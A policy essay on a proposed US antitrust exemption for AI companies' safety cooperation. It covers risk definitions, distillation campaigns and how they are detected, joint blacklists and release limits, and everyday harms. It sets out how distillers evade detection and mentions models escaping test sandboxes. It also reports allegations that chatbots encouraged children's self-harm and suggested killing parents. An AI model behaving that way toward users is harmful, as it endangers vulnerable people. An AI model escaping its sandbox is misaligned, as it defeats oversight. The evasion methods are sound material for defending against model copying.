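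The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar figure, according to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The commentary, written by a non-lawyer, interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run experiments. That breadth may be right for incident reports, because an escape is a useful early sign of trouble. It looks like a weak reason for companies to take products off the market together, unless the escape points to something worse.

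Even with better wording, the problem of measurement would remain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, AI that improves itself, or a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. People may agree on what a biological weapon is but disagree on how much help a model must give before the model counts as dangerous. The proposed federal framework that the paper criticizes would leave a federal testing center to work out the methods later, together with the companies it tests.

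The narrow view's main selling point is weaker if no accepted test exists, because the companies in a pause will choose their own test and a judge will have trouble telling whether they stopped out of real concern or because it suited them. Felstead's trigger-based design at least makes companies name the test in advance, which is harder to manipulate than a danger they describe after deciding to stop. An independent tester would also help. Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obeyed would have no antitrust problem, since complying with a law is not a conspiracy, but Congress would still need to write the thresholds.

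### Keeping a closed list up to date

Any closed list will omit dangers that its drafters did not foresee or take seriously. California's SB 53 has no separate item for AI that improves itself. Ten months after SB 53 became law, the Schiff–Banks bill gave that risk its own clause. If Congress had copied SB 53's three hazards into an exemption in 2025, companies worried about self-improvement would have had to argue that it was a form of escape from control.

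Congress could correct such omissions by amending the statute, but it acts slowly. According to Just Security, 20 months passed between the agencies' cybersecurity guidance of April 2014 and the law that followed it. The Schiff–Banks bill nevertheless sets no date for reviewing its list.

A scheduled review would be the mildest remedy. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, to the SB 53 definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It has no such duty for the definition of "catastrophic risk". An antitrust exemption would instead need regular review of the hazards it covers.

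Congress could instead let an agency add risks by regulation. This would be faster, but it would weaken the main advantage of a closed list. An official could add "election misinformation" and give the election agreement the protection that Congress had withheld, and a later official could take it away. California's legislators were wary of a much smaller power. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced this with the yearly recommendations to meet opponents' concerns.

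A compromise would let the agency add only hazards as severe as those already listed, and have each addition expire after a year or two unless Congress adopted it. The companies could then respond quickly to a new danger, but they would need to know whether a pause already under way would stay protected if the addition expired, because customers could sue over the months the pause continued after that.

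## The case for adding national security and defenses against distillation

A list that covered only catastrophes would leave out a Chinese company that copies an American model's programming skill and sells it for less, since that doesn't directly kill anyone. The sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill want to cover such copying anyway, because it can also give a foreign military skills that it would otherwise have to develop itself. They also favor cooperation because no single company can see a whole copying campaign.

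### How a distillation campaign works

In distillation, a developer uses a strong model in the ordinary way, by sending it prompts, but sends thousands or millions of them, saves the answers and trains a weaker model on them. The developer cannot copy the strong model outright because it never gets the weights, but its own model learns to give similar answers.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four uses for the strong model. A distiller can have it write new training examples, spell out its reasoning step by step, clean errors out of existing data, or grade the weaker model's work. Grading matters most for tasks that are hard to check. For example, it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program still works after someone has rewritten it in another programming language.

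Much distillation is legitimate. Google distills its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, who runs a security research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026). The American companies object to competitors that distill their models in breach of the terms of service, usually through fake accounts.

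Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but Chinese developers can buy access from "transfer stations", which are resellers of American models. Their requests reach Anthropic from the reseller's accounts, mixed with other customers' coding and translation work and often routed through servers in Hong Kong or Singapore. When Anthropic closes an account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

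### Why detection takes several companies' data

CNAS sorts the signs of a campaign into four types, and a distiller has a way to hide or blur each one.

| Type of sign | What might give a campaign away | How a distiller hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators | Many accounts share one payment method | Buys accounts from resellers |
| Network origins | Requests come from a lab's known servers | Routes them through other countries |
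| Behavioral patterns | Hundreds of accounts switch to a new model overnight | Mixes them with ordinary customers' requests |
| Prompts | Thousands of similar requests target one skill | Spreads them over several companies |

Prompts are the hardest part of distillation to hide, because the model has to receive them. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but a distiller does harm by sending tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If the distiller splits them evenly among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company may see too few to notice.

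A developer may not see all the traffic even to its own model. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. Anthropic may therefore see little of a distillation campaign that runs through Amazon.

CNAS wants companies to pool account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But an ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, and distillers vary their wording, so the companies would need a kind of hash that is similar for similar texts.

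### What the companies and the government disclosed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all spoke publicly about distillation in February 2026. According to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China, repeating its allegation that DeepSeek had taken parts of ChatGPT. OpenAI also described how distillers changed their methods as its defenses improved. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract its model's reasoning, but did not explicitly say who was behind it.

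Anthropic published the most detail. It attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic made some of these attributions with help from industry partners that had seen the same activity on their own systems, which is decent evidence that pooling information works.

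It is hard to tell how much 16 million exchanges would help a lab. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimates that they contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Even a third of that would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training its R1 model, though CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". The labs' shares were very unequal. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges, or under 4 billion tokens at Lambert's rate. But these figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic caught.

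In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and had spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

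Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have treated several versions as one.

### What the companies will discuss with each other

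The agencies recommended that companies compare what they see, and some already do. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose other members are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

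The Forum's director, Chris Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked a House subcommittee on 4 June for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law. He was blunter at the hearing. Just Security quotes him as saying that members have taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns".

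Toner heard much the same in private. Companies share some data under the 2015 cybersecurity law, but their lawyers tell them to limit what they share. The law doesn't fit distillation well because its drafters had malware and break-ins in mind, whereas a distiller uses a commercial service in the normal way under a false name. It was also due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

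Antitrust law may not be the only obstacle. The companies are fierce rivals, and they lose nothing by citing the law as a reason not to help each other. But the legal risk does begin to rise roughly where Meserole draws the line between identifying distillation and countering it.

### How much of the American lead distillation has cost

Meserole also told the subcommittee that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between four and six months. These are one expert's estimates, from the head of a group whose members want help against distillation.

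The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, put the gap in cyber skills between closed models and open-weight ones (those that anyone can download) at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, according to Just Security. The ranges overlap, and they compare types of model rather than countries.

Neither estimate shows why the gap shrank, and close observers disagree about the cause. The three agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that a US official told Reuters distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the primary factor. Sokhansanj points out that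 DeepSeek made by far the fewest requests of the three labs that Anthropic caught, yet still has some of China's most powerful models.

A proper test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. As CNAS explains, no outsider has the model or the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead infers that distillation is worthwhile, since companies in such a competitive market would not otherwise put this much effort into it. That is a good reason to believe that distillation helps, but it is little evidence of how much.

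How wide an exemption should be depends partly on how much of trailing labs' catching up is due to distillation. If most of it is, stopping distillation might restore a lead of many months, and Congress could reasonably accept some loss of competition in return. If only a little is, the only kinds of cooperation worth protecting are those that reduce competition least.

### Sharing indicators

Exchanging warnings carries the least antitrust risk. When the Justice Department and the FTC approved the sharing of cyber threat information in 2014, they reasoned that it was technical and limited and did not include prices. The same is true of most signs of distillation. An exemption would mainly save time, since an engineer could call a counterpart at another company without waiting for a lawyer.

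Account records still require care because they can reveal who a rival's customers are and how much they buy. CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users and any commercial information unrelated to the threat.

An antitrust exemption would also leave in place the Stored Communications Act's restrictions on what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether this covers sharing across an industry.

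### Jointly refusing suspect customers

Suppose Anthropic bans a reseller and tells OpenAI why. If OpenAI checks its own records and then bans the reseller too, it has made its own decision. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers in that case exchanged information that helped them avoid fraud by buyers, but they did not agree on how to treat those buyers.

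If the two companies instead agree that each will ban any customer the other bans, they have created a shared blacklist, which is a group boycott. It would be close to the boycotts that courts have treated most harshly, because the target may be a rival such as DeepSeek, or a reseller that supplies one, and access to the best models helps a rival compete. The companies would have a reasonable defense that might well succeed, though this is not certain. Each already forbids these customers to use its models, and nobody has a right to buy under a false name.

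The greater harm may fall on customers who have done nothing wrong. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity. A startup that one company wrongly suspects can normally go to another, but a shared blacklist could cut it off from every leading model. The startup might not know it is under suspicion, because the agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter" the answers they give suspected distillers.

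Services such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to whichever company's model suits it best, are a hard case. They are useful to distillers because they can hide who the real customer is, but many ordinary app developers find them useful too. A blacklist that included these services would cut off their honest customers, who would also lose a convenient way to switch between AI companies. CNAS would invite the services to join the companies' defense.

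The government could instead choose which foreign entities to cut off. CNAS proposes that the president bar American companies from serving designated foreign entities. Companies that obeyed such an order would need no antitrust exemption. But resellers can close and reopen under a new name faster than officials can designate them. As a compromise, the statute could exempt a joint ban by companies from antitrust law for a few weeks while the government decides whether to adopt it.

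### Jointly limiting a model's release

The most ambitious idea is to keep powerful new models from the general public for a while. Anthropic did this alone with a preview of its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, by offering it only to selected partners. Restricting access this way would do little to prevent distillation if OpenAI sold a comparable model to the public, so Just Security argues that the companies should be able to act together.

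Such an agreement would limit output, and a court might find it illegal per se. It would also affect far more people than a blacklist. Every customer outside the trusted group would have to wait, including American hospitals and small software firms that have never distilled anything. Meanwhile, the companies could keep using the models themselves, giving them an advantage over everyone who builds competing products. The agreement would delay foreign copying, but nobody can yet estimate with much confidence for how long.

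### Whether the harm falls on the public or the company

Critics can fairly reply that distillation threatens the AI companies' revenue at least as clearly as it threatens national security. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, whether the competitor is foreign or American. The Office of Senator Jim Banks complains of attacks that "replicate advanced AI models at a fraction of the cost", but customers generally welcome competitors that can make a similar product for less money. The skills that the three agencies list as distilled include creative writing and customer service dialogue. If a Chinese company copies those skills, OpenAI loses money, but it is hard to see who else would.

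Some Americans benefit from Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, believes that most American AI startups use Chinese open models somewhere in their products. Those startups would bear some of the harm if joint defenses made the models worse or delayed their release.

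Sokhansanj doubts that distillation is theft. Copyright does not protect text an AI wrote without enough human authorship, distillation does not copy a patented method, and a trade secret claim is weak when anyone with an account can see the model's answers. On this view, a broad exemption could let the leading companies combine against competitors whose copying the law otherwise allows. Sokhansanj would still let companies cooperate against fraudulent access under an exemption, mostly by sharing indicators of it.

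Meserole argues that distillation helps foreign rivals build models that state-linked hackers can use against the United States, and that releasing those models openly then gives criminals the same abilities without the original safeguards. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* documents some military use, describing published papers on distilled models for surveillance and cyber operations. The experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024, however, which are now far out of date.

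The argument about safeguards is weaker than it looks, because anyone can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to answer questions it used to refuse, whether or not its maker distilled it from an American one. The effect of distillation is that capable open models arrive sooner. Delaying them by a few months could be very valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time to repair their software.

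Congress cannot easily separate commercial harm from harm to national security by listing skills in the statute. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's abilities in programming and carrying out long tasks. Those abilities earn Anthropic a great deal of money and are also much of what an attacker needs to break into a computer network.

### Whether limiting the item to covered nations is enough

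The Schiff–Banks bill gives distillation special treatment only when the copying serves one of the four covered nations. This limit prevents the most obvious abuse, because American companies could not use that provision to act together against an American startup that distilled Claude. The limit also reflects a judgment about which countries are adversaries, and Congress is entitled to make that judgment.

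But a limit by country only partly answers the objection. All six companies that the agencies accused are Chinese, and Chinese developers supply many of the cheap models that most threaten the American companies' prices. The limit would therefore still allow joint action against many of the rivals that the leading companies have most reason to fear. Distillation is also not unique to China. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. The limit also would not help customers who are blacklisted by mistake or subscribers who have to wait for a model.

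A better approach would be to make the threshold depend on the conduct. The bill's clause on unauthorized access could keep its low threshold for warnings. For joint bans and limits on release, Congress could require a significant threat to national security, as the bill's clause on covered nations already does. Companies could then act together against a campaign to extract hacking skills from their models, but each would have to decide for itself whether to ban a Chinese firm that was copying its model's customer service skills.

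## The case for including content, bias and other everyday harms

AI probably hurts far more people today through fraud, sexual deepfakes, bad advice and biased decisions than through weapons or foreign espionage. An exemption limited to catastrophes and national security would not protect companies that worked together against these harms. A broad definition would protect them, including the two companies with the election agreement.

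Nobody appears to have drafted a statute giving AI a broad American antitrust exemption, and civil-rights and child-safety groups do not seem to have asked for one. The case for it comes mostly from people who accept the reasons for an exemption but want something milder than a statute.

### The nearest proposals

*Safety Haven* (Duus, 2024), a prize-winning project from a course on AI governance, comes closest to making this case. It argues for an antitrust safe haven for "AI safety research", which Duus defines as "any research that contributes to the safe and beneficial development of AI", including work on ethics and governance. Researchers disagree about which of these fields matters most, and Duus does not choose between them. Duus describes the paper as exploratory and leaves the haven's design to later work. The proposal also covers only research, so it would easily include a joint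 study of how chatbots answer suicidal users but might not include an agreement on how they must answer.

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) calls on the antitrust agencies to announce that cooperation on AI safety is "not only allowed, but also expected". It leaves "safety" undefined, though it praises an ethics code signed by Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican, which suggests a broad meaning. It proposes enforceable standards under government supervision, modeled partly on the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a ban on competitive bidding in an earlier version of that code.

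Even the Brookings commentary is cautious about content. It quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, and agrees with him. When the New York Times asked Kanter whether media outlets could work together to suppress misinformation, he called this "a thorny issue" and said that safety need not come at the expense of competition.

### What European law already allows

The fullest legal analysis, Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), concerns the European Union. It examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies and treats bias, disinformation and loss of privacy, as well as catastrophic accidents, as reasons to cooperate.

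Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 101(3) excuses an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Hua and Belfield count ethical and safety improvements among the benefits, so a European company could defend a shared fairness standard on grounds that an American court might refuse to consider.

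| Cooperation | Possible everyday use | Main legal risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmarks | Compare how fairly models treat different groups | Shutting rivals out of the standard | Open process, fair access, freedom to ignore it |
| Bias bounties | Pay outsiders who find bias | Leaking confidential technology | Disclose only what the report needs |
| Incident sharing | Describe failed safety tests | Revealing research plans | Publish, or pool anonymously through a third party |
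| Release norms | Withhold a tool that makes deepfakes | Agreeing to limit output | Voluntary advice or partial release |

Most cooperation against everyday harms belongs in the first three rows, where Hua and Belfield think fairly simple precautions would usually be enough. They propose no new exemption. An agreement to withhold a product is much riskier, whatever harm it prevents. This is a problem for supporters of a wide definition, because the cooperation that is easiest to defend is also the cooperation that least needs an exemption.

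One good argument for including everyday harms is that the benefits of many everyday safeguards can be measured. Companies that rely on Article 101(3) must prove the benefits of their agreement, and Hua and Belfield expect this to be harder for keeping research from malicious people than for something measurable, such as the battery life of fire alarms. Two companies could show a judge how often their chatbots gave suicide methods to test accounts before and after they adopted a common safeguard, but they could not easily show how many epidemics a joint pause had prevented.

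### Whether competition weakens everyday safeguards

A chatbot that ends a flirtatious conversation with a 14-year-old may lose that user to one that continues it. An image generator that refuses to undress the person in a photograph loses a customer. Supporters of a wide definition can fairly ask why Congress should worry about competitive pressure on safeguards against weapons but not on safeguards like these.

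The economic theory that competition can undermine safety does not require the harm to be catastrophic. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, models companies deciding when to deploy a risky AI system. If the first to deploy gains an advantage, competition can make them all deploy too soon, and this becomes more likely as their technology becomes more alike. In the same model, companies can also deploy too late because they wait to learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own.

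The argument that competition cannot protect outsiders also applies to several everyday harms. The victim of a scam did not choose the chatbot that wrote the email, and a rejected job applicant did not choose the employer's software. Self-harm is different because the victim is usually the user, though a child or someone in a crisis is poorly equipped to compare chatbots.

One reply is that companies also compete on safety. Hua and Belfield themselves call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter", citing the damage the Cambridge Analytica scandal did to Facebook. A parent may pay more for a chatbot with better protections, and a common standard could remove a company's reason to exceed it.

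The second reply is that one careful company can often do a lot of good alone. A company that handles conversations about suicide well makes its own users safer whatever its rivals do. With biological weapons, though, one careless company can undo everyone else's restraint. Deepfakes and fraud fall somewhere in between, since a determined customer will look for a less restrictive tool but a casual one may give up. The need for joint action is therefore real for some everyday harms but fairly weak for others, so an exemption covering all of them is a poor fit.

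### Harms that are already happening

These harms are already being reported. Over the past two years, several families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged their children to kill themselves, supplied methods and discouraged them from seeking help, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*. The paper also describes parents who found that an AI system had been encouraging their son to mutilate himself and had suggested that killing his parents would be a justified response to limits on his phone.

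These are allegations, and the America First Policy Institute acknowledges the usual response, that when millions of young people use a product, some will inevitably talk about suicide and act on it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is roughly 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month. The estimate includes everyone who had such a conversation, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

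Visible harm is a strong reason to act, but not necessarily to exempt competitors from antitrust law. Families can sue, and legislators can look at actual cases and require every company to adopt the same safeguard. Neither remedy would help much after an engineered epidemic. Companies might still agree on a joint standard before legislators act, and if that standard is a voluntary benchmark, it is probably already lawful.

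### Whether a short list would condemn everything else

A narrow exemption might make agreements about the harms it leaves out easier to challenge than they would be with no exemption. A plaintiff suing over the election agreement could argue, by what lawyers call negative inference, that Congress considered which AI agreements to protect, chose six risks and left out elections, so it must have regarded other agreements as illegal.

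The text of the Schiff–Banks bill gives this argument little support, because the bill creates a defense for covered conduct and prohibits nothing. Section 3(d)(2) of the Senate version preserves private lawsuits over "any violation of the antitrust laws that is not exempt", but the plaintiff would still have to prove a violation. However, no clause requires courts to judge uncovered cooperation as they did before.

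The U.S. Senate sponsors' one-page summary adds to the doubt by listing "coordination on actions outside of covered AI security risks" among the things companies are liable for. Taken literally, this would make a joint study of biased hiring software illegal, which the bill does not do. Just Security more accurately says that coordination outside the covered risks would get no protection and would remain subject to "all existing remedies". A judge would follow the bill's text, but the summary might make a company lawyer less confident about approving a meeting.

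Television offers a useful precedent, because Congress once exempted work on a content standard from antitrust law and then let the exemption expire. The House approved the idea by 399 votes to 18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FIRST OFF* (1989), which reported that such discussions would otherwise violate the Sherman Act. The final law (U.S. Code, 2017) let the industry develop voluntary guidelines on violence for three years from December 1990, but it did not protect any agreement that led to a boycott. According to a bill from the 105th U.S. Congress, broadcasters adopted guidelines in 1992, but public concern about television still rose substantially.

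Shortly before the exemption expired, an association of independent stations asked the Justice Department whether it could carry on with the guidelines afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994) applied the rule of reason and stated that the department had no present intention to sue, so the end of the exemption did not imply a prohibition. The department thought the guidelines might even benefit competition. Parents who are unsure how violent programs are may keep the television off, so reliable guidelines could increase viewing, much as reasonable safety standards increase demand for a product.

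That is encouraging for voluntary AI standards, but the facts were very favorable. Each station still chose its own programs and could ignore the guidelines without facing a boycott. The U.S. Department of Justice contrasted the guidelines with an older broadcasting code that barred commercials shorter than a minute from advertising more than one product. A court had found that rule illegal per se in 1982, after the government argued that it raised the price of airtime. The letter described only the department's own intentions, so private plaintiffs could still have sued. Congress had also once approved of work on television violence, which it has never done for chatbots' answers about elections.

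### What a savings clause would do

Congress could address the negative inference by adding a savings clause, a provision that preserves existing law on matters outside a statute's scope. The 2015 cybersecurity law, on which the sponsors modeled the Schiff–Banks bill, has several. Under the U.S. Code section *Construction and preemption*, nothing in that law limits "otherwise lawful disclosures" between companies or bars them from starting new information-sharing arrangements. The bill borrows the law's list of forbidden conduct but not these clauses.

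A closer model is the U.S. *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, which gave some antitrust protection to bodies that write technical standards. Its last section preserves "the antitrust treatment under existing law" of groups that set standards outside the act's scope. An AI statute could likewise preserve the existing antitrust treatment of cooperation on risks it doesn't cover.

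Ordinary antitrust law would still apply to the election agreement, so the clause would not make it lawful. But the plaintiff could no longer use the bill's omission of elections as evidence. The clause would almost completely answer the negative-inference argument in one sentence, without widening the exemption. Lawyers would still advise caution, as they did before the bill was written.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

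The main objection to a wide definition is that people disagree about which speech is harmful. When each company sets its own rules, users who want a chatbot to discuss disputed claims of election fraud and users who don't can each look for a product they like. If the leading companies agree on one rule, users who dislike it have no good alternative.

Bias raises the same difficulty. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group would repay but only 40 in the second. A model that approved exactly those who would repay would approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. To approve 50% of each, the bank would have to turn down 10 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 10 in the second who would not. People who care about equality can defend either policy. A fairness benchmark has to score one policy higher, and if every major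 developer adopted that benchmark as a binding rule, banks would have trouble buying a model built on the other policy.

Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to give a child suicide methods, so self-harm looks less divisive, but an agreement on it would soon reach harder questions, such as whether to alert a teenager's parents or what to tell a dying adult who asks about assisted suicide where it is legal. Companies can also shape such rules to their own advantage. Hua and Belfield warn that influential companies could skew norms on publishing dangerous research against rivals and new entrants. A shared standard that required costly age checks could similarly disadvantage a small chatbot company.

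A list of content harms is also hard to keep short. The television exemption was meant to address violence, but the Senate's 1989 version added drug use and sexually explicit material at the request of Senator Jesse Helms, the Los Angeles Times reported. The final law covered only violence. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had a similar concern about antitrust in general, that accepting one social goal as an excuse for restricting competition could let in "myriad other such factors".

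### Covering only illegal material

Supporters can answer much of this by limiting the list to material that is already illegal. Legislators would then have decided what counts as harmful, and no customer could complain of losing a lawful choice. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* takes this approach to child sexual abuse material. It asks states to ensure that their laws cover AI-generated images and to create a safe harbor for good-faith prevention efforts, though it does not present the safe harbor as an antitrust exemption. Child sexual abuse images are the easiest to justify including, and companies already exchange digital fingerprints of them. Sexual deepfakes of real adults would be a reasonable addition because publishing them without consent has been a federal crime since 2025.

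The limit works less well for fraud and discrimination. Fraud is illegal, but a scam email can look just like one a security firm writes to train a client's staff, so a joint ban on producing such emails would also block honest work. Whether a hiring model's unequal results are illegal may depend on the employer's reasons and the alternatives it had. An exemption for preventing "illegal discrimination" would leave companies to settle those questions among themselves before any court did. Congress could reduce both problems by protecting the exchange of tests and warnings about illegal uses, but not agreements on what every product must refuse.

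Limiting the list to illegal material would also exclude many of the harms that make the wide definition attractive. Most conversations about self-harm and most false statements about elections are lawful, so the election agreement would remain largely unprotected. Companies that wanted a common rule on those subjects would have to persuade a legislature to impose it, and the rule would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

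## The case against any exemption

Some critics would refuse an exemption even for work against biological weapons. Four of the most powerful of these critics spoke in Washington on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei asked for a waiver in an essay.

### What officials and senators said

At Georgetown University, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected mainly to companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said the regulations they wanted would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that if they also wanted an exemption, everyone should be "deeply suspicious". Ferguson presented his remarks as personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) describes them as the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed the request.

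A cartel usually fails because its members cheat or new firms start selling what the members hold back. An exemption would let AI companies write down an agreement and police it openly, and expensive regulation could keep new firms out. In his essay, Amodei asked for both a waiver and government help in making safety standards binding. But a company sincerely afraid of its own products might ask for the same things, so the requests are weak evidence of motive. Ferguson's objection also applies less to the Schiff–Banks bill, which contains an exemption but no new rules for newcomers to meet.

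Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the labs were asking for "a liability exemption" and that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold them liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Bessent conflated two requests. OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for disasters, but Amodei had asked for a waiver for safety conversations. An antitrust exemption would stop subscribers from suing over a joint slowdown, but a family could still sue if a chatbot helped someone kill one of its members.

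Liability is also a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is enormous. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that amount does not deter it any further. Liability works better against fraud or bad medical advice, where the company can pay the damages. Bessent's argument is therefore stronger against a wide exemption than against one limited to catastrophes.

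The following week, Bessent told CNBC that the labs "can slow down any time they want to", according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had already told companies to stop if they thought they were about to destroy the world. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four such powerful companies collude. Both senators' remarks come from a Politico report reposted by Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Bessent and Cruz are right that a company can lawfully slow down alone, but some companies want an agreement because one firm's restraint achieves little.

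Cruz and Hawley both sit on the Senate Judiciary Committee, which has the Schiff–Banks bill, but they were answering the chief executives and neither mentioned the bill in those remarks. Some Republicans have been willing to support an exemption as a defense against China, but the reaction in September suggests that it is harder to sell as a way to slow AI development. The Schiff–Banks bill would allow an exemption for either purpose.

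The administration's tone varied. In September, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By October, Law360 reported, the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", business jargon for building protection against competitors.

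### The Chamber of Commerce's canvass

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber chose the experts, describes them as preeminent and politically varied, and prints their answers without names.

The experts had two positions to choose from. The first was that companies need no exemption because existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from disguised restraints. The second was that companies need "an exemption or guidance" because agreements to slow innovation are risky whatever the motive. The second option combined two very different remedies, so people who wanted guidance without a statute had no obvious choice. Four of the seven published answers favor guidance without a statute.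 One of them finds neither option quite right, another calls both true, and a third picks the second option but rejects the exemption in it. Two more answers oppose an exemption without asking for guidance, and only the remaining answer appears willing to accept an exemption.

The Chamber concludes that "virtually no one" wanted Congress to write a special exemption. A canvass like this is useful for collecting arguments, but it cannot show how common a view is among antitrust lawyers, since another organizer might have invited different people. It is also weak evidence about how broad an exemption should be, because the question concerned slowdowns, the hardest kind of agreement to defend, and did not cover whether limiting an exemption to a short list of risks would make it more acceptable.

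One expert preferred guidance because officials can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a statute that technology has made outdated. This flexibility is a drawback for a company planning a joint project over several years, as the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines showed. Another expert recommended business review letters but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

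### Safety as a pretext

Several opponents suspect that companies would use safety as an excuse to limit output. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Hanley and Rao similarly describe the companies' request as a ruse.

A joint slowdown could be profitable even if the companies never discussed prices. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on a new model, largely to keep up with the other three. If all four skip a year, each saves $10 billion and loses few subscribers, since no competitor offers anything better. They save the same amount whether the danger cited to justify the slowdown is real, exaggerated or invented.

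The companies would also risk losing customers to developers outside the agreement, who could catch up. A slowdown is therefore most profitable when every capable developer joins, which is also when it does the most for safety, so a judge could not use the number of signatories to tell a sincere agreement from a cynical one.

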